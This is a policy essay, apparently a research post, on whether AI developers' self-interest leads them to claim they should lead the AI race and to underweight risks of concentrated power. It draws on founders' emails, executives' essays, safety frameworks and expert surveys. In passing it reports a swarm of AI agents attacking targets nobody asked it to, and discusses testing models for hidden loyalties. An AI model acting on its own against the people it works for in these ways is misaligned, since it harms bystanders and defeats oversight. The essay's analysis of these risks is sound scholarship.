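In *Contra Scott on SURA* (Vitalik, 2026), Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, compares Plan C with an openly domineering tweet by an American technology entrepreneur and concludes that the two plans are functionally almost identical. In both, the proponents argue that AI is dangerous and that they are the good guys, so they should speed up. Buterin asks people to act in ways that would improve the world if everyone did the same. He quotes Scott Alexander's earlier distinction between "asymmetric weapons", such as honest debate, which work better for people who are right, and weapons such as violence, which work equally well for everybody. A reckless developer can argue with as much conviction as a responsible one that the most responsible developer should lead.

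Suppose five developers each believe that they are the safest. At most one is right, so an outsider who knows only that a developer believes this should put the chance that it is true at no more than one in five. The developer knows more than the outsider, but so do the other four, and each reached a different answer.

The argument requires only that a developer be safer than whoever would lead in its place. If four companies all fear the fifth, and the fifth really is the worst, all four are right. But if two developers each name the other as the likely alternative, at most one is right, and if each of three fears the next in a circle, at least one is wrong. The history of the field looks more like the last two cases. OpenAI's founders feared DeepMind, Brockman and Sutskever came to fear what Musk might do, and Anthropic's founders left OpenAI.

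Two rival developers can both be right to call themselves the most responsible if they measure safety differently. One may consider wide access safer, and the other secrecy. They then disagree about values or about the world, and the symmetry test can't show who is mistaken. But each has chosen a measure by which it does well, and its stake in the outcome could easily have influenced that choice.

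The best reply to Buterin is that rival developers do differ in how responsible they are. When a doctor and a quack each claim to be the better healer, nobody concludes that they are equally good. Someone will probably lead, and refusing to compare the candidates means that money and speed will determine who does. Outsiders can compare companies by whether they let independent evaluators publish, how well they protect their model weights, and whether anyone can remove the chief executive. Alexander also rejects the charge that he would rather win than bargain. *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes a reply in which he repeats that his first choice is a mutual pause that includes governments, and his second is a pause among the most safety-minded companies.

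So the symmetry test is a reason to start out sceptical of a company's claim to be the most responsible developer, though good evidence can overcome that scepticism. The evidence has to come from outside the companies, because the test casts doubt on their own sincere beliefs. Even then, the best company may not be good enough. Bengio rejects each company's claim that only it would deploy AI morally, and holds that none of them is prepared to build AI safely.

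Brockman's emails show how such a belief can go wrong. In January 2018 he told Musk that OpenAI was "uniquely" on course to solve safety, at least in broad strokes, within three years. Nearly nine years later, Bengio still describes increasingly capable systems that nobody knows how to control. Optimism about timing was common, and Brockman was writing to a donor whose support he wanted, so the claim may have been partly a pitch. But the argument for OpenAI to lead depended on it being unique, and Brockman can't have had much evidence for that in 2018.

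A developer that really is safer can still do harm by entering the race. Let $r$ be the risk of catastrophe if a rival leads unchallenged. A newcomer is safer than the rival by $d$ and has a probability $p$ of overtaking it, but the extra competition adds $c$ to the risk whoever wins. The overall risk becomes

$$r + c - pd,$$

so entering helps only if $pd > c$. With invented numbers, a newcomer that is 5 percentage points safer and has a 40% chance of winning must add less than 2 points of risk through competition. If its founders think they are 7 points safer and have a 60% chance, they will believe they can afford to add 4.2. Moderate optimism about two numbers has more than doubled the damage they are willing to do. They also have little reason to estimate $c$ with care, since everyone bears that cost and it never appears in the accounts.

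The formula also shows why the argument encourages growth. In December 2018, Musk estimated that OpenAI had a 0% chance of mattering beside Google without a dramatic change in resources. If $p$ is zero, competing has no safety benefit. Musk concluded that OpenAI needed billions of dollars a year immediately or should give up.

### What leading requires

In a July 2017 email, Sutskever had already set out what OpenAI would need to take the lead. He proposed increasing its stock of graphics processors from 600 to 5,000 and its staff from 55 to 200 by January 2020. He also wanted to "lock down an overwhelming hardware advantage", ideally through exclusive access to new chip designs. He wrote that, with the funding, OpenAI had a real chance of setting "the initial conditions under which AGI is born".

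There is a sound case for trying to lead. Researchers can't study the dangers of the most capable models without access to them, and in 2017 a small nonprofit had no prospect of training them. The case for secrecy is also serious. In January 2016, three weeks after OpenAI announced itself to the public, Sutskever wrote that if AI suddenly improved very fast and safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything would help any unscrupulous person with enough hardware. He concluded that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI, and said that "open" meant everyone would benefit from AI once it existed. He added that sharing the science was still the right policy for the time being, at least for recruitment. A version of this view did reach the press. Brockman drafted an answer for a fact-checker at *Wired* warning that giving research away might not be the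 best approach in the longer term.

A responsible leader and a would-be ruler both need more chips than anyone else, the best researchers and as few leaks as possible, so an observer may be unable to tell them apart for years. The investors who supply the billions will also want their money back. The argument doesn't specify when the leader has enough power, either. A rival can always catch up, so a leader who sincerely wants only enough power to be safe may keep concluding that it needs more.

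Altman saw part of this problem in 2015. He proposed paying researchers competitive salaries and giving them shares in start-ups backed by his investment firm, Y Combinator, so that their gains would not depend on what they built. He thought this "should eliminate some of the conflict". By 2017 the founders were negotiating over shares in the AI company itself. In their September email objecting to Musk's control, Brockman and Sutskever also confessed that they had let the prospect of a financial return in two or three years drive their decisions. They had not pressed the question of who would control AGI because they thought their own shares were good enough, and had been ready to "sweep the long-term AGI control questions under the rug".

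Two developers of advanced AI report that their personal stake made them neglect the danger of concentrated power, which is about as direct a description of this bias as one could find. The admission is more credible because they wrote it in private, years before any lawsuit, and it embarrassed them. But it has limits as evidence. They were still negotiating, and a confession can soften an accusation. People are also poor judges of their own motives, and these two may, unusually, have blamed themselves too much. They also corrected the problem once they noticed it, within days of nearly signing the deal.

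Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI added another private record. His court filing quotes Brockman's diary for 6 November 2017, less than seven weeks after that email, and presents it as an admission that the co-founders "secretly had other plans". OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* accuses Musk of serving his own interests as well. It says that early in 2017 he had OpenAI send a team to help with Tesla's self-driving software, and that Tesla later hired a member of that team, Andrej Karpathy. If the founders told Musk one thing and privately intended another, they deliberately misled him, which is different from being biased. If they changed their minds as the need for money grew, they may have been biased, or they may have been responding sensibly to the price of computing. A court ruling on whether someone broke a promise would not settle which of these people judged the risks fairly.

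### Will the power be checked or shared?

In September 2017 Musk wrote that he would "unequivocally" control the company at first, but that this would "change quickly" as a board of 12 to 16 people formed, leaving him with about a quarter of the influence. He added that he should probably lose if everyone else on such a board opposed him. A responsible leader might promise this, and Musk may have meant it.

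The rules Musk proposed in the same email would have made that promise easy to break. New directors could join only if all but one of the existing directors agreed, so any two directors could block a newcomer, and Musk would have had the right to appoint four. Brockman and Sutskever answered that it was a bad idea to create a structure in which he could become a dictator if he chose, especially when other structures would avoid this. Their standard is a good one for this premise because it depends on what an arrangement permits rather than on good intentions.

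OpenAI's Charter promises that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious" project comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start assisting it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. No other promise of this kind goes so directly against a company's commercial interest, and OpenAI left the promise in place when it restructured in 2025.

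But OpenAI itself decides whether a rival qualifies under the clause that would require it to stop competing, and a developer that believes itself the safest will seldom decide that one does. The belief that justified a developer's entry into the race therefore also makes it hard for that developer to leave. Several of OpenAI's competitors call themselves safety-conscious, and late in 2026 it was still competing with all of them. Each refusal to stop might be reasonable on its own. An outside panel could apply the same clause without judging its own competitors.

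In *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), OpenAI's chief executive returns to the company's founding fear of concentrated power. He writes that either a few companies will hold power through superintelligence or people will hold it in a decentralised way, which he calls much better. He promises to put general AI in as many hands as possible and to have democratic processes, not only AI companies, make the key decisions. The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles* points out that he omits an alternative, a wide field of competing providers. If decentralisation means that everybody has access, OpenAI can remain a central provider and still count as decentralising power.

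Access to a capable AI can let a small firm compete with a large one and help citizens scrutinise officials. But a customer can't inspect the model for hidden loyalties, and a provider can withdraw the service or keep its best systems for itself. Altman also expects there may be periods when OpenAI has to trade some "empowerment" for more "resilience". That is sensible if a model could help someone make a pathogen. He promises to be transparent about such changes, but he names nobody outside the company who could refuse one. A leader would find the case for delaying access most persuasive when the technology was most powerful, which is also when the delay would benefit the leader most.

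### The safety movement and the call to leave

Groups other than companies also reason this way. Richard Ngo, who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, argued in *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* (2024) that the AI safety community is "structurally power-seeking" because it raises large sums, seeks influence in governments and AI companies, and favours people who share its concerns when giving out jobs and grants. Ngo didn't accuse its members of selfishness, and allowed that their strategies might be right. But he argued that outsiders can't easily distinguish these strategies from ordinary ambition, and that societies have strong defences against groups that gather power. He wanted the community to work harder at being legitimate, for instance by informing the public.

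One reply is that any movement that wants to prevent something needs influence, which is why environmentalists raise money and lobby ministers. That is true, but most environmentalists don't work for the industry they want to restrain. Douglas (2026), in *The Siren Song of the Inside Game*, describes pressure on people in AI safety to work with AI companies rather than hold them to account in public. Coefficient Giving, by far the field's largest funder, once made a grant that secured a seat on OpenAI's board, and it has never directly funded campaigns for a pause. Junior researchers hesitate to criticise companies they may want to join. Douglas is partly reporting impressions and hearsay, and an outsider's campaign for political support is also a bid for power. Still, the incentives he describes would make a community more likely to believe that the responsible companies should lead, even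 if nobody in it reasoned badly.

Alexander (2026) gives a different reply in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, arguing that the leaders of AI companies gave the same warnings before they had companies, and in some cases before there was an industry. He also cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics, in which over half saw at least a 10% chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. This is good evidence that self-interest didn't create the fear of AI, but little evidence that it didn't create the further belief that the people who feel this fear should be in charge. Altman wrote his 2015 email before OpenAI existed, but a month later he proposed himself for one of its five seats.

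In October 2026 Bengio asked safety-minded employees to leave the frontier companies, drawing partly on his own experience. He writes that for years he fell into "the trap of motivated reasoning" and believed what he needed to believe to continue work he loved. He grants that employees have real reasons to stay, including far more information and resources than outsiders have, but he thinks safety work inside the companies isn't slowing the race enough.

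Alexander's objection applies here. If the careful people leave and the company continues, less careful people will run it when care matters most. Mowshowitz answers that reasonable versions of quitting probably help even then, because they raise the alarm. Some recent evidence for this comes from the researcher Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a public warning. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reported that important colleagues still at the company publicly endorsed his view. The episode supports both sides, because his departure drew attention and people who had stayed made the warning harder to dismiss.

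Departures would also remove the staff most willing to distrust their employer first, so those who remained would, on average, consider the company more responsible, even though no one had learned anything new about it. The staff most willing to distrust the company also help guard against an AI-enabled coup, but this becomes a weaker reason for them to stay as AI takes over their work.

Bengio also has a stake. He founded LawZero, a nonprofit that aims to build AI that is safe by design, and in his letter he tells readers that it lacks "people like you". He too says that his organisation is on a better path than the others. Unlike them, it has no shareholders, and the governments of Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to its work. Having no shareholders removes one source of bias, but others remain, such as pride in the project and the need to keep funders convinced.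 Benton instead left Anthropic's safety team for METR, which evaluates AI companies' systems from outside and has no model of its own to put in the lead.

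## What AI companies have said and proposed about their own power

If self-interest distorts how AI companies rank the three risks, they can be expected to give the risk from their own power less weight than informed outsiders do, and to propose firmer remedies for dangers posed by others than for those they pose themselves. Their essays, safety policies and published research allow a rough check of both predictions. Much of the evidence concerns Anthropic, because it has published the most about its own power. A company that says little on the subject may be more biased, but there is less evidence to judge it by.

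### Three essays by Anthropic's chief executive

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei asks readers to imagine a country of 50 million people in a datacenter, each more capable than any Nobel Prize winner. He warns that the country might have hostile goals, put everyone else out of work, or change the world too fast. Terrorists might also use some of its people to cause destruction, or a dictator or a company might use the whole country to seize power. Amodei worries more, probably substantially more, about people using AI to seize power than about small groups using it to destroy. The opposite ranking would be more useful to a company that keeps its model weights secret.

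He then ranks the possible culprits by severity, starting with the Chinese Communist Party, followed by democracies that are competitive in AI and then undemocratic countries with large datacenters. He puts AI companies fourth, which he finds "somewhat awkward to say". Companies control datacenters and frontier models, know best how to use them, and in some cases have daily contact with tens or hundreds of millions of people, whom they could try to brainwash. He ranks them below states because they lack a state's legitimacy and infrastructure, and because many of the steps they would need to take to build an autocracy would be illegal or highly suspicious.

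Amodei's ranking of the most powerful governments above companies is easy to defend, and the pseudonymous estimate of who might end up controlling the future has the same order. His ranking of undemocratic countries with datacenters above AI companies is more doubtful. He judges by access to AI, political power and history of repression, and frontier companies have the best access to AI. By his own account, most of these countries don't have companies that build frontier models, and their governments would have to expropriate the datacenters to misuse them, whereas a company already controls its own. A moderate bias could decide a ranking this close, though nothing in the essay shows that it did. The ranking also leaves out the possibility of a company and a head of state acting together, although Amodei does write that the connection between AI companies and government must have limits.

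Amodei's proposed remedies differ more than his rankings do. He wants to ban sales of chips, chip-making tools and datacenters to China. He would support new civil liberties laws, and perhaps a constitutional amendment, to guard against abuses by democracies. He thinks ordinary corporate governance is probably not adequate for AI companies, but he suggests scrutiny and public promises for them. A company might promise not to stockpile military hardware, not to let one person use large amounts of computing power unaccountably, and not to turn its products into propaganda for itself. These promises are specific enough for outsiders to check, which is more than most companies offer, but a company could withdraw them.

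By June, Amodei wanted binding rules for developers. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares frontier models to aircraft and proposes that qualified outsiders test every model above a certain computing threshold. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other dangers. The government could block a model that posed unacceptable risks. Such a law would bind Anthropic as much as its rivals, so the proposal is evidence against the idea that Amodei wants firm rules only for others.

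But the power to block would apply only to those four dangers, so a regulator couldn't use it against a model that it thought would give its developer unaccountable power. Amodei has a respectable reason for keeping the list narrow. He wants protection against political favouritism, and a government that could block any model for making a company too powerful might block models from companies it disliked. The test for automated research also covers part of the problem, because a company whose AI does the research depends on fewer employees, and employees might refuse to go along with a coup.

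Elsewhere in the June essay, Amodei proposes four legal limits on governments:

- Fully autonomous weapons would have to respond to courts, legislatures and other lawful oversight.
- Nobody could use such weapons domestically.
- Agencies could no longer buy personal data in bulk for domestic surveillance.
- Anyone facing government action would have a right to AI as capable as the government's.

He recalls that the East India Company took on some qualities of a state, and writes that neither governments nor companies can safely have full control of AI. He proposes new laws on state power but mostly encourages companies to reform themselves. For companies, he proposes only the model tests and more separation of power within each firm. His example of such separation is a trust that Anthropic already has, though he asks the industry to look for stronger mechanisms.

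*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) called for slower progress. AI had begun to speed up AI research, and a swarm of AI agents had attacked targets that nobody had asked it to attack, in an incident involving OpenAI and the model-sharing company Hugging Face. Amodei opens by listing the risks of losing control of AI, misuse for cyberattacks and bioterrorism, and serious economic disruption. Concentrated power isn't on that list, although in the next paragraph he warns that a developer who holds back may leave AI to authoritarian powers. His plan starts with evaluators embedded in each company, followed by coordination among companies in democratic countries and then between governments.

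Amodei's January essay surveyed dangers, June's set out a legislative programme, and September's responded to recent events. Because their purposes differed, the essays are weak evidence that company power mattered less to him as the year went on. In February, Angelo (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei expresses deep discomfort* that Amodei was uneasy at how power in the AI industry had become concentrated "overnight" and by accident. In a later exchange on X with the investor Gavin Baker, he wrote that AI "structurally" tends to concentrate power, whatever the regulation. He repeatedly names the danger but seldom proposes a rule against it that somebody outside the company could enforce.

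### What the other developers say

OpenAI has opposed concentrated power since its 2018 Charter, and Sam Altman addressed the subject again in his 2026 principles. Other developers have mostly described it as a danger from their competitors. Mark Zuckerberg, who controls most of the votes at Meta, argued in an open letter in July 2024 that publishing model weights would keep power from concentrating in a few companies. Meta was then giving away the weights of its Llama models. A year later, citing new safety concerns, he wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to publish.

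One would expect this change if a company's interests shape its beliefs, but Meta's models had also become more capable, which is a legitimate reason for more caution.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, told the American programme *60 Minutes* in April 2025 that he worried about bad actors using AI for harm and about systems becoming too autonomous to control. A single interview is weak evidence of which risks he leaves out. Amodei credits Hassabis with the idea of an AI regulator modelled on FINRA, the body through which the American securities industry regulates its own brokers under government supervision. Musk has feared an AI dictatorship for longer than most, but his concern was that the heads of other companies would become dictators.

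### What safety frameworks and laws cover

In a safety framework, a developer commits itself to certain precautions when a model reaches a given level of capability. The frameworks that the main American developers had in force in late 2025 covered much the same dangers:

| Developer | Dangers covered |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI that improves itself |
| Google DeepMind | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, automated AI research, models that might evade control |
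| Anthropic | Weapons of mass destruction, automated AI research |
| Meta | Cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons |
| xAI | Malicious use, loss of control |

None of them set a threshold for the power a model would give its own developer. OpenAI had removed persuasion from the capabilities it tracked this way and left it to other policies, even though mass persuasion is one of the few tools of autocracy a company could use without an army.

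The law has a similar gap. California's SB 53, a 2025 law, requires large developers to publish a framework for catastrophic risks. These are roughly risks that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve a model helping someone make a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control. An executive who used a perfectly obedient model to take over a government would not clearly fall under any of these. The EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closer to covering this case. Companies that sign it must always assess the risks of weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The code lists concentration of power among other risks they should consider, but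 lets them judge whether their own models pose it.

In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic instructs them to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic itself, seize power illegitimately. A model that followed this instruction would be an obstacle to a coup by Anthropic's own leaders. But Anthropic writes the constitution and trains the models, so those leaders could change both.

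### How outside experts rank the same danger

Leaving a risk out of a framework suggests bias only if the risk is serious enough to include. The survey of 272 experts, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, offers the best outside comparison. In three anonymous rounds between September and November 2025, the experts read one another's ratings and reasons and could revise their own. For each risk they knew about, they spread 100 points across five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this twice, first assuming that companies and governments carried on as before, then assuming that both took pragmatic, cost-effective precautions. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or a global collapse of democracy within five years.

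| Risk | Mean severity, out of 5 | Chance of catastrophe | Chance with precautions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| Misalignment | 3.44 or less | about 17% | 9% |

The order means little because the margins of error overlap. For power centralization, the 95% interval runs from 12.1% to 24.8%. But the experts evidently consider it comparable to dangers for which developers have thresholds. When they were asked to pick the three risks that worried them most, 23.5% included power centralization, second only to weapons and cyberattacks at 26.8%.

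The comparison has weaknesses. The survey's definition of the risk also covers the unfair distribution of AI's benefits, so someone who expected huge inequality but no loss of political freedom could have given it a high score. Everyone answered the question about top concerns, but only people who claimed expertise in a risk rated its severity, and specialists may overrate their own subject. People who volunteer for such a survey may also be unusually worried about AI.

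Only nine of the experts worked for frontier companies, so the study can't show whether insiders would have answered differently. Giving the same questionnaire to several hundred company employees would be a more direct test. If they ranked power centralization as high as the outsiders did, the gap in the frameworks would need an explanation other than biased beliefs. For instance, employees might believe in the danger but have no authority to add it to a framework.

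### What companies choose to study

What a company researches is another sign of what it takes seriously. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, drawn from 9,439 papers on generative AI published between January 2020 and March 2025. The papers came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and six American universities. Company research increasingly concentrated on aligning and testing models before release. Only 4% of the companies' papers dealt with high-stakes questions about AI in use, such as misinformation, medical and financial applications, and products that persuade or addict.

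The universities' share was only 6%, so most of the neglect is common to both groups. The companies did neglect some subjects more. After adjusting for shared authorship, Strauss and colleagues counted 53 university papers on misinformation and 8 from companies, although the universities published only a little over twice as many papers overall. On persuasion, flattery and similar behaviour, the counts were 16 and 6, close to the overall ratio. Still, six papers in five years is very few if, as Amodei thinks, a company could use its products to brainwash its customers.

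The study doesn't measure research on power concentration. The researchers chose eight categories for an AI model to sort the safety papers into, and concentrated power wasn't one of them. A paper on the subject would probably have been classified under policy and governance, which the companies consistently gave low priority. Strauss and colleagues attribute the gaps to commercial incentives and to a philosophy that treats the model itself as the source of danger. If people who already held that philosophy went to work for the companies, its prevalence there would be a selection effect.

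The wider field may share the blind spot. The Oxford economist Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, complains that fears of malicious superintelligence have overshadowed AI's political and economic dangers, including the risk that human-level AI could radically concentrate the world economy and break democratic institutions. If people with nothing to gain from this neglect share it, the companies' self-interest can't fully explain it, though their influence might help to spread it. In Strauss and colleagues' data, other researchers cited Google DeepMind's work on generative AI more often than that of the four most-cited universities combined.

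### Whether anyone could test for it

The gap in the frameworks may exist only because concentrated power is hard to test for in a model. The danger depends on who gives the model orders, how large the company's lead is and whether a board or court can stop its leaders. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* supports this explanation, arguing that technical safeguards on models can't resolve structural dangers such as this, and that the work belongs to competition policy, labour protections and governance. A safety team that leaves concentrated power to competition authorities may be dividing the work sensibly. Executives may also honestly doubt that they have much power. Several companies compete at the frontier, and some legal scholars deny that the industry is anything like a monopoly.

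This explains only part of the gap, because some parts of the danger can be measured. A company could test its models for hidden loyalties and check whether they obey an unlawful order from the chief executive. It could count how many employees can use a model with its safeguards removed, or limit how much computing power one person can direct without a colleague's approval. Amodei's own proposal about unaccountable use of computing power could become a threshold of this kind. The frameworks also cover loss of control, which was hard to test when developers first wrote them, so difficulty of testing is not enough on its own to exclude a danger.

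### Accusations of regulatory capture

Some critics suspect companies of exaggerating danger to shape the rules, a form of regulatory capture. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* compares Amodei's proposals to an approval process designed by a drug company and so costly that generic drugs never reach the market. It describes restrictions on open-source AI as one pillar of his plan. A milder piece in Lawfare, a publication on law and security, notes that he has "significant skin in the game", which may affect his analysis of policy.

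Amodei replied to this charge in his exchange with Baker, saying that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow frontier companies and give smaller competitors an advantage. SB 53, which Anthropic supported, exempts companies with revenue below $500 million from its main duties. The model tests that Anthropic favours would be stricter at the frontier, and its version of pacing would slow the best models without restraining those that are catching up. These measures would shrink Anthropic's lead somewhat, so its proposals don't fit the crude accusation that it wants to crush small firms.

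Rules that exempt small companies could still favour the largest ones, because an exemption protects a challenger only until it becomes a serious rival. If compliance cost $20 million a year, to use invented numbers, a company with $50 billion in revenue would spend 0.04% of it, while a challenger that had just reached $500 million would spend 4%. Companies that publish their models' weights face a further burden, because they can't recall a model after release and so have to satisfy a regulator beforehand. That burden may be justified, since nobody else can recall the model either. Amodei answers that open weights do little to spread power, because they shift it towards whoever has the most chips. He is probably right that they aren't enough, but this conclusion also suits his own company, which has many chips and no open models.

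Some AI executives play down the risk of extinction, which complicates the accusation that companies talk it up to win favourable rules. Yann LeCun, while he was Meta's chief AI scientist, dismissed such fears as nonsense. Amodei rejects the view that misalignment is inevitable, or even probable from first principles, and criticizes "doomerism". Meta's interests may help explain LeCun's view, because the company was then publishing its models' weights and stood to lose from strict rules on release. But this explanation is easy to construct afterwards, and LeCun had technical reasons for his opinion that critics should answer on their merits.

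In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026), who studies politics and the internet, argues that Amodei asks for too little. He agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but objects that Anthropic was winning that competition and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei, its chief executive, called for slower progress. Karpf grants that Amodei's concern may be genuine, but adds in a summary of the article, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), that Amodei wasn't worried enough to delay the sale. Karpf argues that if a company's interests and its moral concerns conflict, the public shouldn't rely on the company to restrain itself, however sincere its leaders are. This argument doesn't depend on proving that anyone is biased.

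### The request for an antitrust exemption

AI companies have asked for permission to slow down together. Competitors who agree to produce less usually form a cartel, which lets each keep its market share without spending money to outdo the others. An agreement to develop AI more slowly would look much the same to outsiders, even if its only purpose were safety.

Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argued that fear of antitrust action may deter companies from testing models jointly or sharing information about dangers, even when this would clearly do good. He looked for ways to allow such work while keeping the core principles of competition law. After Anthropic raised the possibility of a coordinated, verified pause in 2026, Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warned that the law might prevent it.

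In September, Altman and Musk, the heads of OpenAI and SpaceX, responded favourably to Amodei's plan. Cheng (2026), in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, called this a rare moment of agreement among the major developers but noted that other forces still pushed them to accelerate. According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, AI companies approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption from antitrust liability that would let them coordinate a slowdown. The administration replied, according to the headline, that the companies were protecting their market position. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported that some senators had already tried to add an antitrust exemption to defence legislation.

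The opposition came from both right and left. The conservative Patriot Post's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) quoted a demand that the companies "stop pretending antitrust law has to be suspended so you can form a cartel". In the liberal *Washington Monthly*, Hanley and Rao's *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026) called the request a ruse and proposed another way to structure safety talks. By November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's main business lobby, was asking in *AI & Antitrust* (2026) whether companies needed special protection at all. One possible answer was that existing law can already distinguish narrow, genuine safety cooperation from collusion.

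This proposal involves the sharpest conflict between risks of any the companies made in 2026. A slowdown could give researchers time to work on misalignment, which is why Amodei says he wants one. But a private agreement about how fast AI may advance would give a few chief executives joint control over a decision that affects everyone. The effect on their rivals would depend on the agreement's terms. If only the leaders slowed down, as Amodei says he prefers, challengers could catch up and power would spread, whereas the leaders would keep their places if everyone had to slow down.

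Amodei (2026) writes that coordinated pacing would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". A critic could take commercial advantage as his motive, but he may mention it simply to persuade companies, which are more likely to accept a remedy that doesn't change their ranking. One test is whether they would accept a slowdown whose pace someone else sets. Amodei apparently would. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists the principles he proposed for legislation in a sequel at the end of November, which include a speed limit to prevent fully self-improving AI. The companies that only welcomed the September plan have not yet shown that they would accept such a slowdown. A broad antitrust exemption would go further than safety requires if competition authorities could approve specific agreements and monitor how companies carried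 them out.

### Anthropic's training delay

In the November sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, to January 2027. He said that no incident had prompted the decision and that Anthropic would use the time to improve security and alignment. The delay is better evidence of sincerity than another essay or support for a law that may never pass, because it immediately sets the company back against its competitors. It doesn't fully answer Karpf, because Anthropic had completed its sale of shares eleven days before the announcement, but shareholders could still have punished the company for the delay.

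The safety benefit is probably small. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group that models AI progress, estimated in December that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Anthropic's smaller-scale research and its competitors' work continued in the meantime. The exact figure is uncertain because it comes from a model of a process that nobody has observed. The estimate also leaves out any effect the delay might have as an example to other companies.

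The announced measures have mixed effects on Anthropic's own power. A delay narrows a leader's advantage, so it slightly reduces the power that Anthropic would gain. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. The pause protects the public from criminals, but if the company keeps using such models itself, it has the exclusive access that Forethought's researchers associate with coups. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before it uses each new frontier model for research into more capable AI. The wait partly offsets the company's exclusive access, but it doesn't apply to every internal use. All three measures are voluntary, so the company's leaders can end them when they judge that the danger has passed.

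## Governments as judges of AI power that they would hold

A good reason to involve governments is that they could delay training at every developer, while Anthropic could delay only its own. But the officials who judge how dangerous AI is may also end up controlling it. In the pseudonymous estimate of who might control the future, heads of government account for most of the risk.

No company has an elected government's claim to make these decisions. Voters chose the government and can remove it, and it is supposed to weigh dangers on everyone's behalf. Unlike a company, it also controls the army and the police.

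Officials can keep the evidence for a threat secret, so the public often has to trust their claims without being able to examine the argument. They also write the rules, including those on their own use of AI. A defense ministry may be an important customer of the companies it helps to regulate, so it can influence the limits those companies put on their models without a new law.

A state includes groups that want different things, though, such as an air force, a treasury and an opposition party. When these groups disagree about the same threat, their disagreement can help outsiders see who is biased.

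### How declaring a threat creates power

In *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), the international relations scholars Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde described what they called securitization. Someone with authority declares that a threat endangers the survival of something people value, such as the nation, and that normal politics is too slow to deal with it. If the audience accepts this, the speaker can do things the rules would otherwise forbid, such as spending money in secret or detaining people without trial. If the audience refuses, the speaker has made only a "securitizing move".

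The theory applies to both real and false threats, because a real invasion and an imaginary one can justify the same emergency powers. Buzan and his co-authors generally preferred ordinary politics, where people can argue about the remedy, but accepted that this isn't always possible.

Officials have a stake in securitizing some AI risks but not others. If a minister persuades parliament that terrorists will soon use AI to make a pathogen, or that a rival state is about to build superintelligence, the remedy will probably give the minister's government more control over AI. People tend to find a danger more convincing when they like the remedy, so the minister may sincerely overrate both dangers. The danger that the government itself will use AI to escape checks on its power is much harder to securitize, because emergency measures would have to restrain the same officials who can declare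 the emergency.

This explains why officials might exaggerate, but not how often they do. Finding that out requires cases where someone later learned the truth.

### The missile gap and the locked phones

In 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile and launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. The next year, American intelligence agencies judged that the Soviets could have 500 such missiles by about 1962. Politicians began to warn of a "missile gap", and John F. Kennedy campaigned on it in 1960.

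By June 1961 the agencies' joint estimate had fallen to between 50 and 100 launchers. Air Force intelligence thought there were at least 120, while Army and Navy intelligence thought there were only a few. After new satellite photographs, the joint estimate fell to between 10 and 25 in September. Historians now put the true number at about four.

Much of this was honest error. The early estimates concerned what Soviet factories could produce, the agencies had little evidence, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted about missiles he didn't have. The disagreement in 1961 looks more like bias. The Air Force stood to receive much of the money for new missiles and bombers, and its estimate was the highest. The Army and Navy competed with it for the same budget, so their low estimate also served their interests, although it was right. But analysts weren't assigned to the services at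 random, so the estimates may have differed because the analysts started from different assumptions about Soviet plans.

Kennedy may have claimed there was a missile gap partly as election strategy, but historians disagree about how much he knew of the evidence against it. President Eisenhower doubted the gap because of photographs from secret spy flights. He wanted to correct the exaggeration, but publishing the photographs would have exposed the flights.

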